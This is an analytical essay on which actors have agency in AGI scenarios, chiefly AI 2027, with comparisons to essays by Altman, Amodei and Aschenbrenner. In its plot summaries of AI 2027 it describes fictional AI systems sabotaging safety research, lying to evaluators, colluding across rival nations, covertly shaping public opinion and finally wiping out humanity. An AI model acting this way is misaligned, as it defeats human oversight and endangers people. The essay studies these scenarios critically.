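# Workers, Civil Society and the Global South in AGI Scenarios

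## What is an AGI scenario, and what does it mean to have agency in one?

An AGI scenario is a step-by-step account of one way artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive and what might follow. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers, forecasters and company leaders write these scenarios, some as predictions and others as warnings, recommendations or planning aids. The main actors are usually a few AI companies, the governments of the United States and China, and the AI systems themselves. Critics complain that scenarios either leave out workers, campaign groups and most of the world's countries or show them only as affected by what others do. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what kind of text a scenario is and partly on what counts as acting in one.

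Definitions of AGI differ. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it.) OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Other definitions compare AI with the best professionals in every field, or require economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Expectations have changed a good deal since then, so the dates are outdated, but the survey shows a gap of 69 years between two targets that many readers would consider the same. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in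 *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI carry social and political values that their users rarely state. "Economically valuable work" measures intelligence by what somebody will pay for, which largely leaves out the unpaid care of children or parents.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best human experts at nearly every task. In many scenarios, AGI leads to superintelligence through AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build the next. The other main requirement is compute, which means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they provide.

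Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that people run together when they talk of AGI "arriving". A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people use it widely. Later still, it measurably changes jobs, security or relations between states. A scenario whose decisive events all take place inside the company has few places for a union or a foreign government, whatever its writers think of either. (Data centres are an exception, since companies have to build them beforehand, and they need land, electricity and tolerant neighbours.)

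### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A numerical forecast attaches a probability or a date to a defined event. Forecasters get their numbers from expert surveys, prediction markets, models of compute growth or extrapolated trends, and none of these methods requires them to name specific actors. The writer of a scenario has to identify the actors and explain what they did, in which order and why.

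Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely to come true. Eli Lifland discusses this problem in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in 2025, and recalls giving a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. Lifland also points out that a scenario made only of likely steps is itself unlikely, because it leaves out surprises. If some very strange event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome for the month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. General strikes, election upsets and sudden export bans are plausibly events of this sort, so a cautious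 writer could leave them out without holding any view about workers or voters.

Professional planners use scenarios to prepare for several possible futures. In the method *Polyscene* (2026) describes, a workshop writes three to five credible narratives and prepares the organisation for each, without forecasting which will come true. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) likewise treats scenarios as a way to see a range of futures, each based on its own assumptions. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has two endings, but its writers offer it as their best guess and state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", "not a recommendation or exhortation".

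A recommendation is a claim about what someone ought to do, and it can be sound even if everybody ignores it. The complaint about missing actors therefore depends on what a scenario is for. Leaving unions out of a prediction is a mistake only if they would have changed the outcome, but leaving them out of a recommendation may be unfair to them even if they would have changed nothing. In a planning exercise, leaving them out is a fault if it leaves the planners unprepared for a future that could well happen. *Polyscene* gives reasons to expect such gaps: workshops consider only a few factors, their members drift towards familiar futures, and the evidence that scenario planning corrects this tendency is mixed.

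The categories still overlap. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, and the industry then adopted it as a timetable and worked to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues use it to show that forecasts help to shape what they predict, because an optimistic forecast attracts money and talent that speed up the progress it describes. A scenario meant only as a prediction can have the same effect.

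### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Scholars of science and technology call such predictions "sociotechnical imaginaries". Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced the concept in *Containing the Atom* to explain why the United States and South Korea treated nuclear power so differently. In the United States, the key idea was containment, and the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape control. In South Korea, the dominant vision was "atoms for development", and nuclear power became part of building the nation. The two visions supported very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement.

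Most scholars now quote a later definition, from a 2015 volume that the pair edited. In it, Jasanoff defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions get their force from shared ideas of a social order that science and technology can make possible, and that will support science and technology in turn. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) note that the 2015 version extended it from nations to companies, social movements and professional societies.

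In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Barkett (2026) identifies three features in the definition. First, imaginaries are normative, in that they contain a view of how people ought to live and who ought to be in charge. Second, people perform them in public, through speeches, essays and policy papers. Much of their weight comes from the speaker's position, and the same paragraph from an anonymous blogger would carry very little. Third, they make contingent choices look necessary, so once a vision is established, nobody raises other ways of organising the technology.

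The last of these features explains most of the concept's appeal to people who study AGI. If a text presents AGI as the next stage of history, readers stop considering a slower pace or different institutions in charge, even though no one has rejected these options. Barkett adds a reason for applying the concept, first developed for states, to companies: the leading AI firms have the technical capacity and money to define what AGI is, and they don't answer to voters. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes the claim that AGI is just around the corner as a "sociotechnical fiction", and argues that such fictions help to control what people can say about the future. The word "fiction" is loaded, because a claim can serve the interests of those who repeat it and also be true. Neither framework shows whether a given prediction is right.

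The concept fits AGI scenarios imperfectly in two other respects. First, according to the Harvard STS (science, technology and society) Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision is not an imaginary unless other people adopt it and start working to bring it about. A scenario that governments and investors act on may qualify, but one that a few hundred enthusiasts read does not. Second, imaginaries are visions of desirable futures, and many AGI scenarios end in catastrophe. Including these scenarios seems a fair extension of the concept, because a warning also contains a picture of the order that would have prevented the disaster and of the people who would run it.

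The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* caution that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites, and that controversies are a better place to find the hopes of less powerful or less organised people. A strike or a planning dispute may therefore be better evidence of what workers and residents want from AI than any published scenario for 2030.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), a conference paper, compares how manifestos from three camps in the AI debate portray human agency. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study present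 harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of labour. Oldenburg and Papyshev read all three as treating the future as fixed unless one favoured intervention changes it, but disagreeing about who can intervene. MIRI looks to governments acting together, with a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen looks to entrepreneurs and markets, and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR looks to marginalised communities, who may refuse to have a harmful system built at all. The researchers call their sample a snapshot, and they do not trace how such visions reach policymakers.

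The label "determinism" is open to doubt, because "disaster unless governments act" is a conditional statement that leaves governments much to decide. The finding about who can intervene is stronger and more useful here. Each camp sees a different group as able to act effectively, and only DAIR gives the leading role to people outside government and business. DAIR's text also draws on decolonial critics, who trace today's distribution of power and of authority over knowledge to colonial rule, and ask who may define the future.

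### Workers, civil society and the Global South

Workers are people who live by their labour, with or without a formal employer, and unions belong with them. One group of workers stands especially close to the technology. Data work is paid human work that produces, labels, ranks or checks the material on which companies train AI. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, charities, faith groups and residents' associations. (Many writers put unions there too. Counting them with workers avoids counting them twice.)

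"Global South" is shorthand for countries in a historically disadvantaged position in the world economy. The term usually covers India and Mexico, which are north of the equator, and does not cover Australia, which is south of it. Some people dislike the term because it groups very rich oil exporters, middle-income industrial economies and some of the world's poorest countries as though they wanted the same things. Its defenders say that these countries share a history of colonial or economic subordination, and that their governments do often bargain as a bloc.

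China is the hardest country to classify. Its government describes it as a developing country and part of the Global South, and at the United Nations it works with the developing countries' main grouping under the name "the Group of 77 and China". It is also the world's second-largest economy, a major lender to poorer states and the main rival of the United States in AI. China's leaders make some of the decisions that drive *AI 2027*, so the claim that the Global South is missing from that scenario is false if China belongs to the Global South. Without China, the claim may well be true of more than a hundred other countries. It is sensible to count China separately, because including it would hide the absence of the rest.

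The groups also overlap. A data worker in Nairobi who joins a union belongs to two of them, and may have interests that the Kenyan government, which wants foreign investment, does not share. A Global South government can therefore have a large role in a scenario in which its citizens do not.

### Four roles and a test

An actor has agency in a scenario if its choices change what happens next. Actors range from those who drive events to those who are absent, so it helps to sort them into four roles. This scale is a reading aid and is not taken from a published framework.

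| Role | What the actor does in the account |
|---|---|
| Decides | Chooses a course of action, and later events follow from the choice |
| Constrains | Blocks, delays or attaches conditions to what a decider wants to do |
| Is only affected | Gains, suffers or objects, and later events run on as before |
| Is absent | Does not appear |

Actors in the top two rows have agency. Those who constrain usually do so through leverage, the ability to make others change course by withholding or granting something they need, such as labour, votes, land, minerals or permits.

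The test of agency is whether the next event would still happen without the actor. Consider an invented scenario: *Port workers refuse to unload a cargo of AI chips, and Company A's new data centre opens four months late. Company B uses the delay to train the first AGI, which puts millions of office workers out of a job.* If the port workers had not refused, the data centre would have opened on time and Company B would have had no delay to use. The port workers therefore constrain what happens, while Company B decides it, because without its choice to press ahead there is no AGI at that point in the story. The office workers are only affected, since no later event depends on them. Even if the scenario had them march on parliament, their role would be the same unless the march changed a later event. The data workers who prepared Company B's training material and the countries that mined the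 metals in the chips are absent from the scenario.

To "remove" an actor here means to remove its choice. With port workers, for example, one imagines that they do what their employer expects and looks at what changes. Removing the actors themselves would make every labourer on a data centre site a decider, since there would be no data centre without builders and electricians. An actor can be indispensable to a scenario and still have no agency in it, if the writer never lets it do anything unexpected.

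Two complications often arise. Sometimes a second cause would have had the same effect as the first. If a customs dispute would have held up the same cargo anyway, removing the port workers changes nothing, and one has to remove both causes together to see that either mattered. The answer can also depend on how far ahead one looks. The strike changes which company reaches AGI first, but if Company A would have got there four months later with the same results for office workers, the port workers changed the next event but not the final outcome.

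The test applies only to the scenario's text. Real port workers may have leverage that the writer overlooked, or the writer may have written a victory for them that no actual union could win. Finding out which requires evidence from outside the scenario.

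## Who acts in AI 2027, and who is acted upon?

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real firm leads the field. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and uses them to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI help. In mid-2026 China's leaders start pulling the country's AI researchers into a single effort around a company called DeepCent. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain has automated coding by March, and by September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human.

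Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. The company's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work and circulate a memo, which somebody leaks to the *New York Times* in October. Amid the uproar, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story splits at this vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of nearly everyone in power. In 2030, a successor that Agent-5 designed with its Chinese counterpart wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, a swing of two votes makes the result 6–4 against continuing. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build safer systems, and the United States ends up in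 control of superintelligence and, in effect, of a world government.

The cast falls into the four roles as follows.

| Actor | Role | Passage that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leaders | Decide | They aim their AIs at AI research and keep the best ones in-house |
| White House | Decides | It declines to nationalise OpenBrain and turns down talks with China |
| China's leaders | Decide | They order the theft of Agent-2 |
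| The AIs | Decide | Agent-4 builds its own successor; two superintelligences write the treaty |
| OpenBrain's staff | Constrain | One leaks the memo; protests keep the chief executive in post |
| American public, Congress and courts | Only affected in the race ending; constrain in the slowdown | Public pressure helps to swing the committee's vote in one ending |
| All other workers | Only affected | They lose jobs, protest and receive benefits |
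| US allies and India | Only affected | They demand a pause and do not get one |
| Africa, South America and the Middle East | Only affected | They "watch uneasily" |
| Unions | Absent | No union appears in either ending |

### The deciders

Almost everything later in the plot of AI 2027 depends on two choices by OpenBrain. The most important, made early, is to concentrate on AIs that can help with AI research. The second, in January 2027, is not to release Agent-2. About 200 people at the company, 50 officials and several Chinese spies know what the system can do.

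The President mostly decides by refusing, which counts as a decision under the test because accepting would have changed what came next. In February 2027, a staffer gives him options up to full nationalisation, but he follows his advisers from the tech industry and adds some security requirements to a contract. In August, Chinese approaches about an arms control treaty lead nowhere. In the race ending, China's General Secretary offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and he nods. He is more active in the slowdown ending, where he makes five trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

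China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2, and its effects go beyond the technology they gain. In October 2027, when safety researchers ask the Oversight Committee to stop using Agent-4, other researchers and executives reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. Without the theft, the gap would presumably have been wider and that reply weaker. China's leaders can make the race closer, but when they come to want a slowdown, they cannot get one without the President's agreement.

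In both endings, the AIs gradually take over decision-making. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray its own government. OpenBrain's system, Safer-4, bargains with it over the resources of outer space, and the two draft a public decoy treaty. The White House receives an honest report of the negotiations, while Beijing hears only about the decoy. In the race ending, AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. After that, presidents and chief executives are also only acted upon. The complaint that workers or poor countries lack agency therefore applies most strongly to events before 2028, when only some people have agency.

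### The footnote on Congress and the courts

When OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which AI 2027 calls "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The scenario briefly explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too out of the loop. It adds that the White House can also help the company by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps holding back its competitors.

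This footnote matters because unions, campaigners and residents usually turn to legislatures and courts when they want to stop a company from doing something. Some of its reasons are stronger than others. Congress is out of the loop only until October, when the leak informs everybody. Congress then subpoenas officials, executives and researchers, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority.

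Whether Congress can act in time depends on how fast AI advances. In the race ending, nine months separate the first superhuman coder from superintelligence, and few lawsuits or bills get far in that time. But AI 2027 also says the progress it assigns to 2027 could plausibly take up to five times longer. Five years would include at least one presidential election and two congressional elections. Congress and the courts are therefore weak in the story largely because events move so fast, and that speed is among the least certain parts of the forecast.

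They also treat the courts as a serious obstacle. In another footnote, they warn of "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the heads of rival companies fought the seizure of their data centres. In the slowdown ending, the consolidation goes ahead because those executives agree not to sue, in exchange for places in the new structure. So a lawsuit can hold up the White House in this scenario, at least if an AI company brings it, but nobody else tries to sue.

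Later in the same ending, the committee gives both main parties the same access to its AI for advice on the 2028 election campaign. It does so partly from principle, partly because members might otherwise leak, and partly because it expects Congress, the public and the courts to react badly to anything else. That expectation constrains the committee even though none of the three has to act.

### OpenBrain's own staff

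In *AI 2027*, employees of OpenBrain change the course of events twice in October 2027. Critics who say that workers are missing from the scenario need to account for this.

The first time is the leak. Without it, the public would not have heard of Agent-4 and Congress would have had no reason to issue subpoenas. The Oversight Committee might still have been formed. AI 2027 says the White House was nervous about the pace of progress even before the memo came out, and was also worried about the power of a private company. Perhaps it would have tightened its control a little later anyway. The leak and these existing worries both pushed towards the committee, and the text doesn't settle whether either would have been enough alone.

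The second time takes up half a sentence. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, "but backs off after intense employee protests". The chief executive then proposes a compromise under which Agent-4 gets some extra safety training and monitoring while the company proceeds at almost full speed, which is roughly what happens in the race ending. The most successful collective action by workers in the scenario therefore keeps their boss in his job and may well help bring about humanity's destruction.

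A third group of insiders, the safety researchers, argues that the company should stop using Agent-4. In the race ending, they lose the vote and are left hoping they were wrong. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts the system down. These outsiders affect the outcome, but only after OpenBrain has vetted them and let them in.

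OpenBrain's staff lose bargaining power over the course of 2027. In May the government demands security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety, the last for fear that they might talk to the press. Losing them does the company little harm because AIs do so much of the work. In June, removing every human researcher would still slow research by half. By September the humans can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing, and a strike would have little effect. The staff still have information, however, and one person acting alone can leak a memo.

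### All other workers

In late 2026, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. AI 2027 mentions the march at the end of a paragraph about the job market and never returns to it. Later events in the scenario would be the same without it.

In the rest of that paragraph, junior programmers are in trouble because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs "are making a killing". By July 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. But unemployment has risen by only 1 percent in a year, well within its historic range, because AI has also created jobs. Economists are divided over the net effect. There is still no mass unemployment when the committee votes.

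Data workers appear in January 2027, when OpenBrain pays "billions of dollars for human laborers to record themselves solving long-horizon tasks". A footnote lists the total as $4 billion, based on roughly 20,000 full-time equivalents working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour. Each full-time worker would earn $200,000 a year, so these are probably skilled professionals rather than the low-paid labellers described in most reporting on data work. AI 2027 doesn't specify where they live or who employs them. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on their recordings, and the workers aren't mentioned again.

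AI 2027 mentions another group of data workers in a footnote about why chatbots invent sources. These workers rated AI answers during training and gave higher marks to claims with citations, so the AI learned to supply citations whether or not a source existed. Their ratings had an unintended effect, but they were doing what the company paid them to do, so under the test they do not have agency.

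By August the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular, but it believes it will lose to China if it stops. It tries to "placate the public with job training programs and unemployment insurance", points to the booming stock market and concentrates on the race. Public discontent at most forces the government to spend money it would otherwise have kept, and that spending lets it continue the research without slowing down. In the slowdown ending, Congress adds a few payments for people who have lost their jobs, and both parties later promise a basic income.

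AI 2027 is oddly silent about workers' bargaining power in 2028. In both endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AIs direct people in building robot factories because there are not yet enough robots to do the work. In the race ending, displaced workers pour in for "eye-popping salaries" and shares, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. In the slowdown ending, AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain how to install each part. AI 2027 notes that the young robot economy will depend heavily on goods from the human economy, and an appendix adds that it will need human mines for its raw materials. For a few months, then, superintelligent AIs depend on miners, dockers and construction workers, yet nobody in the scenario strikes or even asks for better terms.

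High pay may be a good enough explanation. AI 2027 also offers another, in almost the same words in each ending: the AIs in government manage the change so skilfully that people are "happy to be replaced". An AI much cleverer than any politician might well be good at industrial relations, but AI 2027 only asserts this outcome, whereas it explains step by step how Agent-2 is stolen and how the robot economy grows.

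### Voters, protesters and public opinion

The public dislikes OpenBrain throughout. In July 2027, 25 percent of Americans approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove, a net rating of −35. In August the rating is falling towards −40. After the leak, 20 percent name AI as the country's most important problem.

All of this happens before the story splits, so the same public anger precedes both endings. In the race ending it makes no difference. When China offers concessions in November, the American public mostly favours negotiating, but the President continues the race. In the slowdown ending, AI 2027 attributes the committee's vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. Public anger therefore makes a slowdown possible in this story but cannot guarantee one, because the outcome depends on how two committee members react to it.

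In the slowdown ending, voters get a chance to act in the 2028 presidential election. In March, most of them want AI to stop, but none of the candidates offers to stop it. They all promise some mixture of beating China and staying safe. The Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, campaigns on the administration's record of keeping OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence. In April, OpenBrain creates superintelligence. In May, the administration releases a smaller version to the public without disclosing that it has been instructed to improve people's feelings about AI.

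The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September. A peace treaty with China and more openness from the government have helped him, and presumably the AI has too. Voters have a real choice, because his opponent wants Congress to control the AIs and the Vice President defends the unelected committee. But the committee could have rigged the election and chose not to, and by November voters have spent six months with a chatbot whose makers told it to make users feel better about AI.

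The biggest popular movement in either ending comes in a chapter called "Peaceful Protests". Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the protests turn into a bloodless coup followed by elections. AI 2027 says the superintelligences of both countries "had been planning this for years". Although the Chinese protesters seem to succeed where the 10,000 in Washington failed, the AIs would probably have found another way without them.

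Organised civil society has an even smaller role. Some AI safety groups and outside experts appear briefly as commentators. In July 2027, an outside evaluator shows that Agent-3-mini, once retrained on publicly available data about biological weapons, could help amateurs make one, but OpenBrain releases it anyway. After the leak, activists talk about basic income and open-source AI, without result. In 2029, with superintelligence running the economy, the narrator asks whether there should be "some kind of debate within civil society" about where things are going, and some people suggest asking the AI.

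### Other countries

Other governments tend to find out late. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3 while OpenBrain uses it only in-house. In August 2027 the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

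After the leak, America's allies realise they have been looking at obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join in. This is India's only appearance in the scenario. The summits have no visible effect in either ending.

Taiwan's passive role is stranger, because its chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80 percent of American AI chips, which gives the island more physical leverage over the AI race than any other place outside the two main powers. In the story, Taiwan is a place China might blockade or invade, and nobody in Taipei makes a decision.

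Poorer countries hardly figure before the split, and afterwards they appear in only a handful of sentences. In the race ending, "the rest of the world" watches the arms build-up in horror. The special economic zones spread to other countries in 2029, which AI 2027 calls "not a hard sell" because early investors have become trillionaires. Each host government must have agreed to give up land, which it could have refused or charged for, but the scenario gives no example of a government doing either. Poverty ends the year before everyone dies.

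In the slowdown ending, Africa, South America and the Middle East watch nervously as they realise they are losing influence in world politics. AI 2027 gives this one sentence, which covers most of the Global South but omits South and Southeast Asia. By 2029 basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty "even in developing countries", though AI 2027 does not explain who pays or on what conditions. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. Poor countries gain a great deal materially, but none of their own choices contribute to this.

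AI 2027 presents narrow control as a danger. In the slowdown ending, the committee wonders whether its AI should serve all humans or just Americans, then avoids the question because it has more pressing matters. An appendix on who ends up ruling argues that moving power from the committee to Congress would be progress, since a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. Even then, outsiders would depend on somebody inside the group caring about them. The same writers' later proposal, AI 2040, would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

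### Why 2027?

*AI 2027* explains, in a note added in November 2025, that 2027 was its writers' most likely single year for AGI at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later, though the title gives many readers the impression that they expected AGI in 2027. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall after the most likely year if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Lifland recalls in the interview with AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story.

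When newspapers reported that the group had changed its dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their estimates had shifted gradually. Since then the dates have moved closer. Kokotajlo's median for the moment when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the nonprofit that published the scenario. In August the same three forecasters estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. At 75 percent, that coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published its newest update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen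 in 2027 After All". (An intelligence explosion is the runaway acceleration that might follow once AIs do most AI research.)

In the August update, the dates now apply only if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. The forecasters admit that they had not made this clear before and that they had been making different assumptions. The dates therefore don't account for delays that workers or voters might cause. If a law, a treaty or a wave of strikes delayed AGI by five years, that would not prove the dates wrong.

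The real world has also departed from the scenario's politics more than from its technology. China's leaders do not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, as they did in the scenario in mid-2026. Public concern has not risen as predicted on the forecasters' chosen survey measure. They call this "our biggest predictive error", although they think people talk about AI much more than a year ago. In the comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them suggests that they should perhaps have left public awareness out when using the scenario to measure the speed of progress, because it does not affect how fast AI improves. Yet in their own slowdown ending, public pressure helps to replace a system that speeds up research seventyfold with one that speeds it up only twentyfold.

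## Do other well-known scenarios have a wider cast?

One small group wrote *AI 2027*, so its narrow cast could be a quirk of theirs. Six other texts make a useful comparison because they were written for quite different purposes. Two are hopeful essays by the heads of AI companies. The others are a call to action aimed at Washington, a recommended plan, a set of futures for policymakers to prepare for, and a warning to investors. Some have dates and a plot. Others mostly describe where the world will end up, which makes it harder to say who has agency in them.

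### Two company leaders on a good future

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September 2024. It is about a thousand words long and describes the prosperity he expects AI to bring. The line that made the news was about timing: superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). (Three thousand days from then would end in December 2032.)

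The essay has almost no plot. AI keeps improving as companies give it more computing power, and people get richer. The main uncertainty is supply. According to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, Altman warns that if AI remains a limited resource, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for rich people. The key decision is therefore whether to build enough chips and power stations, which Altman leaves to an unspecified "we".

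Workers get one paragraph. Altman expects most jobs to change more slowly than people think, and remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The lamplighters in this comparison are only affected: they lose their trade and later generations get electric light. (Real lamplighters did more than that. New York's went on strike in April 1907 and left much of Manhattan dark, though this did not save their jobs.)

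A few weeks after Altman, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a far longer essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, assuming that everything goes right. In this scenario, most diseases become curable, poor countries grow quickly, and a coalition of democracies gets and stays ahead of its rivals in AI. The essay is deliberately one-sided. Amodei set out the dangers in a 20,000-word companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January 2026.

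Barkett compares the two essays using critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that examines what a text includes, leaves out and presents as natural. Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei, for example, complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts a doubling of the human lifespan. Both writers present AGI as the next stage of history, as when Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. Both raise risks but quickly absorb them into an optimistic story. And both barely mention their companies yet make them look indispensable, because somebody has to build the AI for the future they describe.

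Barkett's finding most relevant to the question of cast is that people in the developing world are the most prominent beneficiaries in both essays, but appear as "objects of the imaginary's beneficence rather than as its authors". This finding is about who wrote the vision, which doesn't determine whether poor countries have agency in it, so it doesn't settle which role they play.

The study has limits, several of which Barkett acknowledges. It covers only two essays, makes no comparison with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and cannot show how readers responded. Imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity between the essays. Barkett's reading is also sometimes harsher than the texts justify. Barkett treats one sentence about "high-stakes challenges" as Altman's only concession to risk, but the same short essay contains the warning about war and AI for the rich. Barkett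 also reports Amodei's most striking prediction about Africa without Amodei's heavy qualification.

### What Amodei says about Africa

Amodei puts income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He imagines developing economies growing by 20 percent a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of AI-accelerated technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per head in five to ten years. Amodei calls this "a dream scenario, not what happens by default", and says he is less confident about economic growth than about medicine.

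The arithmetic barely holds. An income of $2,000 per head growing at 20 percent a year would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, slightly below China's current level of roughly $13,000. This ignores population growth, which at 2.5 percent a year would extend the time needed to catch up with today's China to about twelve years.

Poor countries' choices do matter in this passage, because the first half of the growth depends on their governments taking advice from what Amodei calls "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He asks how to get them to do so "while respecting the principle of self-determination", and expects some to be keen and others sceptical. On his figures, a government that refused would get growth of 10 percent instead of 20, and after ten years income per head would be about $5,200 instead of $12,400 (again ignoring population). By the test of agency,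 such a government has a large say over its own economy but none over the AI. Amodei asks how to win its consent, but not what it might want the technology for.

In his section on health, he gives less weight to the possibility that people will refuse. He suggests that gene drives, which spread an inherited trait through a wild population, could wipe out disease-carrying mosquitoes with "one or a few centralized actions". Those actions would still need someone's permission, and in August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government stopped a malaria project that was releasing genetically modified mosquitoes, after years of research there.

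Amodei treats individual refusal as a problem because people who opt out of AI could fall further and further behind. He rejects coercion but hopes that better public understanding of science will change their minds. Anti-technology movements, he writes, have historically been "more bark than bite", but he makes an exception for technologies such as nuclear power, where the obstacle was a collective political decision. The exception is considerable, since unions and campaigns try to bring about such decisions, but nobody in the essay makes one against AI.

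Amodei gives civil society its biggest role under dictatorships. He imagines giving everyone an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and thinks it could help dissidents across the world. In rich democracies, he expects citizens to demand access to life-extending treatments and governments to respond. Workers have a smaller role. As long as AI can do only 90 percent of a job, he expects the remaining 10 percent to expand and keep almost everyone employed. Eventually, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense, which will make a "broader societal conversation" necessary. He doesn't say who would take part, and he doesn't mention unions.

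### Situational Awareness and the two-country race

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. It is a series of essays, some 165 pages in all, that combines a prediction with a call to action. Aschenbrenner predicts AGI by about 2027, after which automated AI researchers squeeze a decade of progress into a year or less. The leading companies guard their secrets so badly that China will steal them unless security improves. In 2027 or 2028, the American government realises what is at stake and sets up a national project to build superintelligence. Whoever gets there first can dictate terms to everybody else, so Aschenbrenner wants it to be the United States and its allies. (Decolonial critics object to this frame.)

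The two governments and a few hundred people in and around the AI companies make the decisions. Among other countries, close democratic allies help build superintelligence, partly because some of them control key steps in making chips. A larger group, which may include non-democracies, receives the peaceful benefits in return for agreeing not to build superintelligence of its own.

Amodei's coalition makes a similar offer four months later, exchanging AI's benefits for political support. Both writers compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. An exchange only makes sense if the other side has something to withhold, but neither writer describes a country turning the offer down or holding out for a better one.

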